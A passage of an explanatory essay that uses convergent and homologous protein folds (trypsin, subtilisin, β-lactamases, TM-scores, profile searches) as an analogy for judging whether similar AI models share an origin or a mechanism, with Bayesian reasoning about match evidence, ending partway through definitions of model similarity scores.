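# Convergent protein folds and the inference from similar AI models to shared origin or shared mechanism

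## Protein folds, neural networks and the two conclusions drawn from similarity

Proteins are chain molecules that carry out most of the chemistry of living cells, and each chain typically folds into a characteristic three-dimensional shape. Two proteins may have nearly the same shape because both descend from one ancestral protein, or because that shape evolved more than once. Biologists therefore do not treat a shared shape as proof of common ancestry.

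People who compare AI models face a similar problem. When two models show matching patterns of internal activity on the same inputs, or give matching answers, an observer may conclude that they work the same way inside or that one derives from the other. Evidence for one of these conclusions is often no evidence for the other. Well-studied enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, include some that share an ancestor but work differently and some that work the same way but evolved separately.

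### Sequences, folds and descent

A protein's chain is made of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds. Their order along the chain is the protein's sequence, which can be written as a string with one letter for each amino acid. Parts of the chain coil into helices, and other parts, called strands, run straight and line up side by side to form sheets. The fold is the overall three-dimensional arrangement of the helices and strands.

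Proteins have far more possible sequences than folds. Kopec and Lupas (2013) note in *β-Propeller Blades as Ancestral Peptides in Protein Evolution* that a chain of 300 amino acids, the median length, could have any of 20^300 sequences, or roughly 10^390. They estimate that about a thousand folds exist in nature, and hold that unrelated sequences have converged on the same ones.

Two proteins are homologous if they are similar because they descend from a common ancestor. Typically a gene duplicates or a species splits, and the copies then accumulate different mutations. Proteins are analogous if they are similar through convergent evolution, without common descent. Nobody observed this history, so biologists have to infer it from what survives. In *Analogous Enzymes*, Galperin, Walker and Koonin (1998) found 105 reactions that are each catalysed by enzymes with no detectable sequence similarity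 to one another. In 34 cases the enzymes also had different folds, which supported independent origins. The remaining cases were less certain, because related sequences can diverge until their similarity is no longer detectable.

### Weights, training and representations

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes on a value that depends on the sum. The builders choose the layout of units and connections (the architecture) and start the weights at random values (random initialization). They then train the network by repeatedly running it on examples, measuring the error in its outputs, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error. In a large language model, the output is a probability for each possible next piece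 of text.

A very small network is enough to show what can match and what can differ. The logical operation XOR gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and otherwise gives 0. *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (2026), an opinion article, points out that a single layout (two inputs, two hidden units between input and output, one output unit) can compute AND, OR or XOR, depending only on its weights. The same layout can also compute XOR in more than one way. Suppose that every unit gives 1 if its weighted sum passes a threshold and 0 if it does not:

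- In network A, one hidden unit switches on when at least one input is 1, and the other when both are. The output unit subtracts the second value from the first.
- In network B, one hidden unit switches on when only the left input is 1, and the other when only the right input is. The output unit adds the two values.

| Inputs | Hidden units in network A | Hidden units in network B | Output of both |
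|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The middle columns are the two networks' representations, the patterns of internal activity that each network produces for a given input. Researchers record the representations of much larger systems in the same form. *How can a neural network be like the brain?* (2023) describes the usual method for comparing a network with a brain. Researchers show both the same images or sentences and fill in a table for each, with a row for every stimulus and, in the network's table, a column for every unit. To compare two models, they replace the brain with a second model. A similarity score then reduces the two tables to a single number.

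A mechanism is the sequence of internal computations that causes the output. Networks A and B behave identically but have different mechanisms. Their representations also differ. Network A has the same hidden activity for the inputs 0, 1 and 1, 0, while network B has the same hidden activity for 0, 0 and 1, 1. A comparison of outputs would find perfect agreement and miss these differences. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of similarity measures by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, accordingly treats scores for representations and scores for outputs as two complementary families.

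Models can also share an origin, in three ways. One model may inherit another's weights, as in fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further. One may be trained on another's outputs, which is called distillation and need not pass on any weights. Or both may have learned from the same data without any contact with each other. A claim of shared origin is therefore vague until the link is specified. Independently trained models are models that started from separate random weights. They may still share data, and in practice the overlap can be large.

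The comparison between proteins and models then runs as follows.

| Protein | Model | Where the comparison is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Weights | Amino acids have a fixed order along the chain, whereas one can renumber a network's hidden units, and move their weights to match, without changing what it computes. |
| Fold | Representation | A protein usually has one main fold, whereas a model has a different pattern of activity for every input and at every layer. |
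| Function | Behaviour | Many enzymes catalyse one reaction or a few, whereas a language model accepts any text, so a test of its behaviour is always a small sample. |
| Descent | Fine-tuning | A protein inherits its sequence through a gene, whereas a model can also acquire another's traits through outputs or data, with no inherited weights. |

Others have drawn the comparison differently. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, a rough note, likens neurons that share the same weights to cells that share the same DNA, so weights correspond to genes. This difference doesn't matter here, because the gene determines the protein's sequence. A bigger difference is in the use of the word "homology". *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* applies it to architectures with a common design heritage, such as ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, two image-recognition networks of different depth. It treats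 convolutional networks and vision transformers as a case of convergence, since they are built on different principles but both classify images well. It describes its analogies as conceptual rather than literal. The distinction between shared design and inherited weights matters a good deal for questions of origin, because two ResNet-50 networks that started from separate random weights have the same architecture but no inherited weights in common.

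### Same mechanism, same origin, or neither

Trypsin, a digestive enzyme from the pancreas, and subtilisin, an enzyme from bacteria, are both proteases, which cut other proteins by breaking the bonds between amino acids. Both do this with the same three amino acids: a serine, a histidine and an aspartate, together called the catalytic triad.

Weiss, Rehm and colleagues (2021), in *Origin and Expansion of the Serine Protease Repertoire in the Myelomonocyte Lineage*, describe the reaction in trypsin-like enzymes. The enzyme holds the target chain so that the bond to be cut lies next to the serine. The serine's hydroxyl group (an oxygen and a hydrogen) attacks the carbon atom at the bond. One piece of the target leaves, while the other stays chemically attached to the enzyme. A water molecule then moves into the gap and frees the attached piece, and the enzyme is ready to cut again. Subtilisin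 works in much the same way.

The two folds have little in common. Trypsin consists of two barrels of six strands each, with the histidine (position 57 in the chain) and the aspartate (102) in one barrel and the serine (195) in the other. Subtilisin has a central sheet of seven parallel strands. In *Structural Catalytic Core in Subtilisin-like Proteins*, Denesyuk, Denessiouk and colleagues (2024) identify its triad as aspartate 32, histidine 64 and serine 221, so the order along the chain also differs from trypsin's. They also found that the supporting amino acids around the triad form different local structures in the two families. Trypsin and subtilisin therefore show convergence of an active site, the small region where the chemistry happens, but convergence of a fold needs separate evidence.

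The active sites of trypsin and subtilisin match closely but not exactly. *Active Site Detection by Spatial Conformity and Electrostatic Analysis* lists the three distances between members of the triad as 7.8, 5.5 and 3.3 ångströms in one trypsin, and 5.6, 4.55 and 4.7 in one subtilisin. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of an atom.) The two enzymes share a set of chemical parts and an order of steps, though the geometry differs somewhat.

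Trypsin also shares its mechanism with a true relative, chymotrypsin, another pancreatic protease. The two have only 20 to 30% of their sequence in common, but *Structural and Catalytic Roles of the Disulfide Bonds Cys19–Cys154 and Cys134–Cys199* describes a remarkably similar fold and an identically arranged triad, and attributes these similarities to a common ancestor.

Mechanisms differ among the β-lactamases, the enzymes bacteria use to destroy penicillin and similar antibiotics. In *Paradigms of convergent evolution in enzymes*, Riziotis, Kafas and colleagues (2024) compare two unrelated families that catalyse the same reaction, one using a serine to attack the drug and the other using zinc. They found no similarity in mechanism. Even within the serine family, whose members share an ancestor, the groups that act as acid and base and the order of the steps vary between enzymes.

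The protein examples now cover all four combinations. The model examples below are constructed from the XOR networks, and for them "shared origin" means only inherited weights.

| | Same mechanism | Different mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared origin** | Proteins: trypsin and chymotrypsin. Models: network A and a lightly fine-tuned copy of it. | Proteins: two serine β-lactamases whose catalytic steps differ. Models: network A and a copy that someone retrained until it worked like network B. |
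| **No shared origin** | Proteins: trypsin and subtilisin. Models: two networks that started from separate random weights and both ended up working like network A. | Proteins: a serine β-lactamase and a zinc β-lactamase. Models: networks A and B, each from its own random weights. |

The model pairs would be classified differently if shared training data counted as a shared origin. XOR has only four possible inputs, so any two networks that learned it from the full list had the same training data. By that standard, both pairs in the bottom row have a shared origin.

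The table's columns are less distinct than they look, because two mechanisms can be partly the same. In *Quantitative Comparison of Catalytic Mechanisms and Overall Reactions in Convergently Evolved Enzymes*, Almonacid, Yera and colleagues (2010) tried to measure how similar mechanisms are. They compared 95 pairs of unrelated enzymes that the standard classification puts in the same functional group. They listed the chemical bonds that form, break or change in each step of a reaction, then aligned the steps of one enzyme with those of the other. Only 42 pairs had significantly similar overall reactions. Of these, about a third had converged on the same mechanism, and most had at least one identical step.

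Riziotis and colleagues sorted 34 cases of convergence with a stricter match of function, and also compared the shapes of the active sites. In 14 cases, at least two catalytic amino acids lined up in space, usually with a similar mechanism as well. In 11, the mechanisms were similar but the amino acids did not line up. In the other nine, the enzymes shared only the reaction. Partial matches occur among both related and unrelated enzymes. For example, *Using mechanism similarity to understand enzyme evolution* describes three enzymes that share a catalytic step and nearly the same three amino acids, although the rest of their active sites differ. A claim that two enzymes or two models share a mechanism is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which steps they share and at what level of detail.

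The result of a comparison also depends on which part one compares. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures, lets users search by overall shape or by the positions of a few chosen amino acids. Rose, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *RCSB protein data Bank*, searched with six amino acids from trypsin, three from the triad and three from the pocket that selects what the enzyme cuts. The search matched 1,281 distinct protein entries. The enzyme classes they list are trypsin and trypsin-like proteases, and they don't mention subtilisin, which shares only the triad with trypsin. The cutting reaction does not dictate the details of the pocket in the same way as the triad, so a search that includes those details tends to find related proteins.

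### How much a match is worth

One rule covers all of these cases. It is Bayes' theorem, written in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% gives odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds are the odds before seeing the match, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the match under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. For a question of origin, it is the share of related pairs that show the match divided by the share of unrelated pairs that show it.

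To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose that 95% of related pairs and 80% of unrelated pairs match on some feature. The likelihood ratio is 95/80, or about 1.2. If the odds of a relationship were 1 to 9 beforehand, a match raises the probability from 10% to about 12%. For a second feature, on which 95% of related pairs but only 0.01% of unrelated pairs match, the ratio is 9,500. A match then raises the same starting odds to more than 1,000 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. Related pairs match equally often in both examples, so the difference comes entirely from how often unrelated pairs match, which is easy to overlook when studying only the pair in question.

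A mismatch is also evidence. On the common feature, 5% of related pairs and 20% of unrelated pairs fail to match, so a mismatch divides the odds that a pair is related by four. A match shifts the odds much less, so the test is nearly useless for establishing a relationship but can still help cast doubt on one.

The catalytic triad is a real example of a feature that unrelated enzymes can share. *The Nϵ‐Rule for Serine, but Not Cysteine Catalytic Triads* examines which of two nitrogen atoms the triad's histidine turns towards the serine. The same arrangement has evolved independently in at least six groups of serine proteases. If each group had an even chance of either arrangement, all six would have this one only about 1.6% of the time, so the article concludes that natural selection probably favours it. When selection favours the same feature in unrelated enzymes, that feature is weak evidence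 that two enzymes are related. Neutral details, which are features that function does not constrain, are more useful evidence. For example, Weiss and colleagues describe how biologists sort out the oldest branches of the trypsin family using the positions of introns, stretches that the cell removes from a gene's message before it makes the protein.

The prior odds depend heavily on how the pair was found. Riziotis and colleagues drew their pairs from a catalogue of enzyme mechanisms in which only 9 to 15% of the pairs with the same function were homologous, which gives odds between roughly 1 to 10 and 1 to 6. But the catalogue deliberately omits homologous enzymes that catalyse the same reaction by the same mechanism, and *Measuring catalytic mechanism similarity* notes that these make up most of the similar enzymes in nature. A similar pair picked from nature at large would therefore start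 at better than even odds of being homologous. Likewise, if someone screens a million unrelated pairs of models for the feature with the 0.01% rate, about a hundred will match by chance, so a pair found this way deserves low prior odds, however striking the match looks.

The ratios for several matches can be multiplied only if the matches are independent under each explanation. Ten independent matches, each with a ratio of 95/80, would give a combined ratio of about 5.6. If all ten follow from one constraint, such as the chemistry of cutting a protein or the statistics of a common training set, they provide little more evidence than a single match.

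Each conclusion needs its own likelihood ratio. The ratio for mechanism compares how often the match occurs in pairs that work the same way with how often it occurs in pairs that do not, and it can be far from the ratio for origin. A matching triad is good evidence that two proteases cut by similar steps but poor evidence that they are related. Matching intron positions are good evidence of shared origin but poor evidence of shared mechanism. For the XOR networks, agreement on all four inputs has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 for either conclusion, because every network that computes XOR agrees with every other. But if two of them each had a spare hidden unit with no connection to the output, training would never alter the weights leading into it, so those weights would keep their random starting values. If those values agreed to eight decimal places, the two networks almost certainly began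 from the same initial weights, but the match would not show whether they compute XOR the same way.

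## How biologists tell common ancestry from convergence

Proteins have far more possible sequences than folds, so unrelated proteins fairly often evolve the same fold but almost never the same sequence. *A vocabulary of ancient peptides at the origin of folded proteins* (Alva, Söding and Lupas, 2015) therefore treats similar sequences as a more reliable marker of common ancestry than similar structures.

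The number of known protein shapes depends on how finely they are divided. *Piecing Together the History of Protein Folds From a Fragmented Evolutionary Record* (Alvarez-Carreño, 2025) lists three classifications of experimentally determined structures, which contain between 3,950 and 6,573 groups, some of them narrower than a fold. Researchers have found about 7,000 additional new folds among computer-predicted structures, but there may be few left to find. *Exploring the protein universe with distant similarity detection methods*, a review by Sahakyan, Mutz and colleagues (2025), describes a survey of two very large databases of predicted structures that found only one new fold but nearly 12,000 new combinations of domains, the compact units that make up larger proteins.

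The argument is harder to apply to distant relatives, because sequences change much faster than folds. Two proteins with a common ancestor may have lost all recognisable sequence similarity and still have similar shapes, just as two converged proteins do. Nearly all the difficult cases are of this kind, and biologists have responded by developing more sensitive ways to detect the remaining sequence similarity and better estimates of how often shapes recur by chance.

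### Sequence identity, profiles and the twilight zone

A program compares two sequences by lining them up, leaving gaps where one chain seems to have gained or lost amino acids, and counting the positions that agree. Some positions will agree by chance. If all twenty amino acids were equally common, two unrelated chains of 100 would agree at about five positions. The probability that they agree at 40 or more is below 10^−25, so even the largest database is unlikely to contain such a match by chance. The probability for 20 or more is about 10^−7, so a search through 200 million sequences would find about 20 unrelated chains that match this well. Real programs also pick the best of many possible alignments, which raises the number of positions that agree by chance.

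According to Sahakyan and colleagues' review, ordinary sequence comparison can usually identify homologous proteins that share more than 40% sequence identity. Alignments of two sequences become unreliable in the "twilight zone" between 20% and 35% identity, and many homologous proteins share less than 20%.

Profiles can detect some distant relationships that plain sequence comparison misses. A profile records how often each amino acid occurs at each position across a family of related sequences. In a family of proteases, for example, the serine that does the cutting is present in nearly every member, while a position on the surface may vary freely. A plain comparison scores a matching serine the same at either position, but a comparison with the profile scores it much higher at the conserved one. The most widely used profiles, hidden Markov models, also record where members tend to gain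 or lose amino acids. Comparing one family's profile with another's is among the most sensitive sequence methods available.

Biologists can detect more distant relationships through intermediates. If A resembles B and B resembles C, then A and C may be related even if they share no detectable similarity. In *TEDLH*, Alvarez-Carreño, Petrov and colleagues (2026) used this idea to link 934,186 domain profiles to experimentally determined structures. Fewer than half of the links were direct. Starting from one domain of a copper-transporting protein in the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, they reached 268 profiles through one intermediate and 165 through two. Representatives of these profiles shared less than 20% of their sequence with the starting domain but closely resembled it in shape.

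That agreement is not fully independent confirmation. Alvarez-Carreño and colleagues accepted fairly weak sequence matches because both domains already belonged to the same structure-based group, and they discarded profiles whose representatives failed a structural check. The library is useful for finding distant relatives, but the links within a group are therefore not evidence that the group was drawn correctly.

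### Measuring the similarity of two shapes

Biologists can compare two structures by rotating one onto the other and computing the root-mean-square deviation, a typical distance between corresponding atoms. A serious flaw of this measure is that it weights every pair of atoms equally, so a few badly placed loops can give a large deviation even when the core matches well. Large proteins also tend to get larger values.

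The TM-score handles this by giving distant pairs little weight:

TM-score = max [ (1/L) × Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²) ]

Here dᵢ is the distance between the central carbon atoms of the two amino acids in the i-th aligned pair, and L is the length of whichever protein is chosen as the reference. The sum runs over all aligned pairs, and "max" means the program looks for the overlay with the highest result. The distance scale d₀, equal to 1.24 × ∛(L − 15) − 1.8 ångströms, grows with length so that long proteins are not at a disadvantage. For a protein of 100 amino acids, d₀ is about 3.7 ångströms. In such a protein, a pair that coincides exactly contributes 1 to the sum, a pair 3.7 ångströms apart contributes a half, and a pair 11 ångströms apart contributes about a tenth. The score lies between 0 and 1.

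Very different comparisons can produce the same TM-score. The score is 0.5 if all 100 pairs of amino acids lie 3.7 ångströms apart, and also if 50 pairs coincide exactly and the other 50 amino acids have no counterpart. The score also depends on which protein's length is used to calculate it. A chain of 50 amino acids that exactly matches part of a chain of 200 scores 1.0 by its own length and 0.25 by the longer chain's. *Systematic discovery of circular permutations across the protein universe using CIRPIN*, which looks for similarity across whole domains, uses the lower score.

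By convention, two proteins with a TM-score above 0.5 probably have the same fold. The CIRPIN article gives the usual justification, which is that random pairs are expected to score below 0.17 and only about one in 1.8 million reaches 0.5. But the AlphaFold database holds more than 214 million predicted structures, so a search through all of it would find about 120 random matches above the threshold.

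More importantly, the threshold concerns shape, not ancestry. *Recognition of analogous and homologous protein folds*, by Russell, Saqi and colleagues, compared distantly homologous pairs of proteins with analogous ones, using 335 pairs of similar structures from SCOP, a database in which experts group proteins by structure and likely descent. The homologous pairs had more sequence similarity than the analogous pairs, whose sequences shared little beyond a tendency to have water-avoiding or water-attracting amino acids in the same places. But the root-mean-square deviation, which measures how closely two backbones overlay, was about the same in both groups, so it was nearly useless for telling distant relatives from lookalikes. The number of gaps in the alignments was also about the same. These results depend on SCOP's judgements of which pairs were related, some of which have since come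 into doubt.

A true relative of haemoglobin can score below 0.7 against it. *Structome-TM* describes a search in which almost all the proteins that scored 0.8 or more against haemoglobin were other globins. Between 0.6 and 0.7, the search also found part of RsbR, a bacterial stress-response protein that is a verified relative even though it has a different function and belongs to a different sequence family.

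### Evidence that folds converge

Simulation avoids the problem of lost traces of ancestry because the experimenter knows where every protein came from. In *In silico evolution of globular protein folds from random sequences*, Sahakyan, Babajanyan and colleagues (2025) evolved 200 proteins in separate runs, each starting with 100 variants of a random chain of 24 amino acids. In every generation, each chain mutated once, and a neural network called ESMFold predicted every chain's structure from its sequence. The program scored each chain by multiplying ESMFold's confidence by the density of contacts within the predicted structure. It then picked 100 survivors from the old and new chains together, with higher-scoring chains more likely to be chosen. After 4,000 generations, it kept only the highest-scoring chains in each generation for another 1,000 generations.

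The final proteins had almost no sequence similarity to one another, but 82 of the 200 closely resembled natural structures. One had become an SH3 domain, a small barrel of strands that occurs in all forms of life, and a search with it found 2,001 natural SH3 structures. Another matched part of a natural enzyme with a TM-score of 0.73 but shared only 7% of its sequence. That score is higher than the one between haemoglobin and its relative RsbR, even though the simulated protein has no natural ancestor.

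Stable folds also appeared quickly. In runs that kept the chain at about 50 amino acids, the successful lineage needed 145 mutations on average, or about three per position. With a population ten times as large, it needed 57. For comparison, natural proteins accumulate 0.2 to 1.5 substitutions per position in a billion years.

ESMFold learned from natural proteins, and the simulation selected for ESMFold's confidence, so the predicted structures might not be real. They might also be real but unrepresentative, because selection steered the chains towards shapes ESMFold had already learned, in which case 82 is too high.

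Sahakyan and colleagues ran several checks on their simulated proteins, all of them computational:

- AlphaFold 3, another structure predictor, gave confident structures for only 83 of the 200 sequences. It relies on finding related sequences, and most of these proteins had none.
- They used a design program, ProteinMPNN, to write new sequences for the evolved shapes. AlphaFold 3 was confident about 182 of these, and 177 had the intended fold.
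- They simulated the physical motion of every protein in water, three times each. In all three runs, 163 kept their shape.

The redesign result shows only that some sequence could adopt each shape, not that the evolved sequence does. The motion simulations do use the evolved sequences, and are based on physics rather than learned patterns. However, they start from the predicted structure and test whether it falls apart, which is easier than finding that structure from an unfolded chain. A predictor's confidence is not enough by itself either. In *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures*, Pratt, Elliott and colleagues (2025) gave AlphaFold 2 sequences made of random stretches repeated end to end. It often folded them into coils of strands that it rated with high confidence but that were physically implausible.

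None of these checks measures how far ESMFold biased the chains towards familiar shapes. It did not reward familiar shapes alone, since 118 of the 200 proteins had no confident natural match, and 101 of the proteins that stayed stable in water had folds unknown in nature. But a few of the simulated proteins also resembled natural ones in sequence, in one case with 35 to 40% identity over a short region, which hints at some bias. Chance can easily produce such matches in short stretches, but the network may also give higher confidence to sequences like those it was trained on. The simulation is good evidence that unrelated chains can easily converge on simple folds, but much weaker evidence about how often they do.

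For natural proteins, the estimates come from large-scale searches. Foldseek, a search program, describes the surroundings of each amino acid with one of 20 letters, so it can compare shapes almost as quickly as text. Barrio-Hernandez, Yeo and colleagues (2023) used Foldseek in *Clustering predicted structures at the scale of the known protein universe* to sort the AlphaFold database into 2.30 million clusters of similar structures. DECIPHER's *Convergent evolution to similar proteins confounds structure search* (2025), a conference presentation from a sequence-analysis software project, reports that about 2.6% of Foldseek clusters and about 1% of matches with a TM-score of 0.5 or more lack sequence support for homology.

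Some of those clusters may still contain relatives whose sequences have diverged too far to be recognized. The argument for true convergence comes from tandem repeats, in which a short stretch of sequence occurs many times in a row. Each copy tends to take the same local shape as the one before it, so the chain winds into a regular coil or stack. Many different stretches can do this, and duplication can create such a chain at any time. Surveys of artificial repeats support the idea that the repeating pattern alone does much to produce the fold. The American Peptide Society's *Protein Space Illuminated* describes one in which adding two glycines between blocks of repeats greatly raised the share of sequences that fold into helical bundles, though only to 0.93%. The same survey found a tightly wound "helical screw" in 133 sequences with eight-unit repeats, while the Protein Data Bank contained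 just one natural example.

The figures of 82 in 200 and 2.6% do not conflict, because they measure different things. The simulation estimates how often a newly evolved fold resembles an existing one, while the cluster survey estimates how many existing groups of similar proteins might have more than one origin. Even if new folds often resembled old ones, most similar pairs in a database could still be related, because each new fold is a single event, whereas duplication and speciation keep producing copies of the folds already in use. The 2.6% is not a firm ceiling, since a cluster might contain both relatives and lookalikes.

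Even rare convergence can mislead a search, because a search selects the best matches. Programs usually report an E-value, the number of matches at least this good that one would expect by chance in a search of this size. For sequences, programs calculate it from the well-understood distribution of the best scores among random sequences. For structures, *Protein structure alignment significance is often exaggerated* (Edgar and Sahakyan, 2025) found that unrelated proteins tend to converge on the same local arrangements of helices and strands, which produces more high-scoring false matches than the usual methods allow for. Popular tools overstated significance by up to six orders of magnitude. In the worst case, chance would produce a match with a reported E-value of one in a million about once per search.

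The error is in the null baseline, the score expected for two unrelated proteins. Real unrelated proteins resemble each other far more than random arrangements of atoms do, because they obey the same physics. A baseline that ignores this makes ordinary similarity look remarkable. Edgar and Sahakyan propose a corrected method for computing E-values and have built it into a public search service.

### Similar folds that turned out to be related

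Cases where biologists mistook common ancestry for convergence are just as well documented. SCOP and its extension SCOPe group related domains into families and superfamilies, and superfamilies of similar shape into folds. For a long time biologists assumed that superfamilies within one fold had converged, only because nobody could detect sequence similarity between them.

More sensitive comparisons undermined that assumption. One can plot each domain as a point on a map, placing similar sequences close together and dissimilar ones far apart. Families from one superfamily form tight clusters, as expected. But superfamilies of the same fold are often linked too, which suggests that the whole fold descends from one ancient prototype. A few links connect different folds through shared pieces of 20 to 40 amino acids.

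Alva and colleagues searched systematically for such pieces. They compared 9,452 domains, no two of them more than 30% identical, first by profile and then by structure. A match between different folds had to have a probability of at least 70% from HHsearch, a profile-comparison program, and a TM-score of at least 0.5 for the matching segments. About three quarters of the related pairs within families met both conditions, compared with fewer than 0.05% of matches between folds, which gives a likelihood ratio of at least 1,500 (0.75 divided by 0.0005). The ratio would be smaller for pairs already known to have the same shape, because many of the matches between folds also failed on shape.

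Alva and colleagues grouped the surviving matches, then set aside 20 groups in which the whole folds were similar and five that came from errors in domain boundaries. This left 40 fragments, each between 9 and 38 amino acids long and present in domains that biologists had thought unrelated. Together, the fragments occur in 130 of the 1,194 folds in the database. One fragment, which binds DNA and RNA, is a pair of helices joined by a tight turn and occurs in eight folds. Alva and colleagues think the fragments descend from short peptides that assisted RNA molecules before folded proteins existed.

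The shape of a fragment might force similar sequences on it, and they tested this in two ways. First, for 36 of the 40 fragments, they found the same local shape elsewhere with no detectable sequence similarity, so those shapes do not require those sequences. Second, they examined how similarity in sequence varies with similarity in structure. Homologous fragments start out identical in both and then drift, so pairs that have kept more of one should have kept more of the other. Analogous fragments never had a common starting point and should show no such relation unless structure constrains sequence. The reference set was 40 of the most common local structures in proteins.

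| Correlation between sequence and structural similarity | Homologous pairs | Analogous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 shared fragments | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| The 40 reference structures | 0.56 | 0.12 |

The contrast is clear, but a correlation of 0.38 is modest. One kind of similarity accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the other (0.38 squared), and for analogous pairs the share is about 2% or less. The comparison is also partly circular, because the fragments were counted as homologous partly because of their sequence similarity. The reference structures reduce this concern, since they were classified as related or unrelated using SCOPe and show the same pattern.

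Shared function is a harder objection to dismiss, because natural selection for the same binding task could favour the same amino acids in unrelated proteins, much as it produced the matching catalytic triads of trypsin and subtilisin. Thirteen of the fragments bind DNA or RNA, and seven hold metal ions or iron-sulfur clusters. But selection would have to produce the similarity across a whole fragment, typically about 24 amino acids long, and closely enough to pass a strict profile comparison, so common descent seems the better explanation for most of the fragments. Alva and colleagues grant that nobody can rigorously prove molecular homology.

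The evidence for common ancestry is also limited to fragments. Two domains that share a piece of 24 amino acids may have acquired everything else separately, in which case calling them simply related or unrelated is misleading. Alvarez-Carreño offers another history for some of the same material. Complete folds can diverge until only one stretch remains recognisable, so a shared fragment may be what is left of an ancestral domain rather than the piece from which several domains grew. Both histories involve common descent, but the domains inherited much more in the second.

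The newest profile searches still find links between groups that databases classify separately. In the TEDLH library, immunoglobulin domains matched 225 other superfamilies over at least 70% of the length of both domains. Some of these may not be relatives. The search used more than 40,000 immunoglobulin profiles and a cut-off of one chance match per thousand searches, so dozens of false matches could occur before the length requirement removed some. A single match with much stronger statistics is more persuasive. Alvarez-Carreño and colleagues examine one, with an E-value of 1.5 × 10^−7, between a superfamily that includes carriers of vitamin B12 and another known as the β-grasp domains. Their structures have a TM-score of 0.59, but the database puts them in different structural classes, its broadest division, mainly because one contains more strand and less helix.

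### Related proteins with different folds

Comparing folds alone can neither establish common ancestry nor rule it out. Alvarez-Carreño compared domains from three superfamilies that contain the β-hammerhead, one of the 40 fragments. Most pairs had clearly similar sequence profiles, but most also had TM-scores below 0.5, the usual threshold for calling two folds the same. Someone who relied on that threshold would have classified those pairs as different folds and might have concluded that they were unrelated.

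A protein's fold can change in several ways. It may gain or lose helices and strands at its edge. Part of the chain may also switch between helix and strand. For example, a strand in a domain of cytochrome f, a photosynthesis protein, aligns in sequence with a helix in the enzyme thymidine phosphorylase. The sequences that form the helix still have a tendency to form a strand, which suggests that one turned into the other. Two copies of a domain can also merge. In another of Alvarez-Carreño's examples, one copy appears to sit inside the other, interrupting the outer copy's sequence halfway.

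Circular permutation, one of these changes, rearranges a protein chain as if its two ends had been joined and the chain cut open somewhere else, so that segments A-B-C-D become C-D-A-B. The protein may keep nearly the same three-dimensional shape, but TM-align, the standard program for computing TM-scores, matches segments in order along the chain and can miss most of the similarity. A low score may therefore reflect a difference in the order of the segments more than in their arrangement in space. TM-align has a setting for such cases that duplicates one structure so that the alignment can wrap around.

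In *The SCOP database in 2020*, Andreeva, Kulesha and colleagues (2020) describe superfamilies that group related proteins with distinct folds, so the classification is no longer a simple tree in which every superfamily belongs to one fold.

### Which evidence counts for most

Taken together, these results suggest a rough order for the evidence that two proteins are homologous, from strongest to weakest:

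1. A significant sequence match along most of both chains. Above about 40% identity this is usually enough, and for small proteins it is much more dependable than structural similarity.
2. A match between sequence profiles that covers most of both domains, holds when either one is the starting point of the search, and agrees with the structural overlay.
3. A series of profile matches through intermediates. Reliability falls with each step. If three links each have an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole series has about an 86% chance.
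4. A sequence match confined to a fragment, which supports common descent for that fragment and leaves the rest of the domain open.
5. A close structural match between large, intricate folds, without any sequence match. DALI, a program that compares the distances within two structures, is a common choice here. Its developer recommends treating scores above 20 as homology, scores from 8 to 19 as probable homology, and scores from 2 to 8 as candidates for further study. These limits come from tests on known families, and larger proteins tend to get higher scores.
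6. A TM-score just above 0.5 between small, simple or repetitive proteins, which is very little evidence at all.

The list covers only evidence for ancestry. Evidence for convergence is much harder to collect, because a failed search for a relationship doesn't show that two proteins are unrelated, and a better method may later show that they share an ancestor. This is one reason biologists still dispute what proportion of similar folds arose separately. Sensitive methods have steadily reduced the number of apparent convergences, but simulations and repeat proteins show that some convergences are real.

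Researchers are in the early stages of trying to build evolutionary trees directly from structures, by estimating how often each letter of Foldseek's structural alphabet changes into another. For two small β-sandwiches (pairs of stacked sheets) with no detectable sequence similarity, the available methods often cannot distinguish a very old common ancestor from two separate origins. Sahakyan and colleagues write in their review that "there is currently no general solution" to the problem of telling homology from convergence in such cases.

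## How similarity between models is scored and how much arises by chance

A close match between two protein structures means little unless we know how similar unrelated proteins tend to be. The same is true of similarity scores for models. Some widely used scores can be high even when both models' internal activations are replaced with random numbers.

### Three similarity scores

The usual scores compare relations between inputs, such as whether two images that produce similar activity in one model also do so in the other. Subtracting one model's table from the other's would not work, because the columns stand for units, and the seventh unit in one model has no particular connection to the seventh unit in another. The models may also have different numbers of units. The definitions below follow *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026). Throughout,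 n is the number of inputs and d is the number of units in a layer, called its width.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each model, one computes the distance between the activity patterns of every pair of inputs, which gives n(n−1)/2 distances. The score is the correlation between the ranks of the distances in the two models:

RSA = corr(rank(D_A), rank(D_B))

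Here D_A and D_B are the two lists of distances. The score runs from −1 to 1. RSA uses only the ranks of the distances, so stretching or squeezing them without changing their order does not affect the score.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts by subtracting each unit's average activity from its column. If X and Y are the resulting tables, then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

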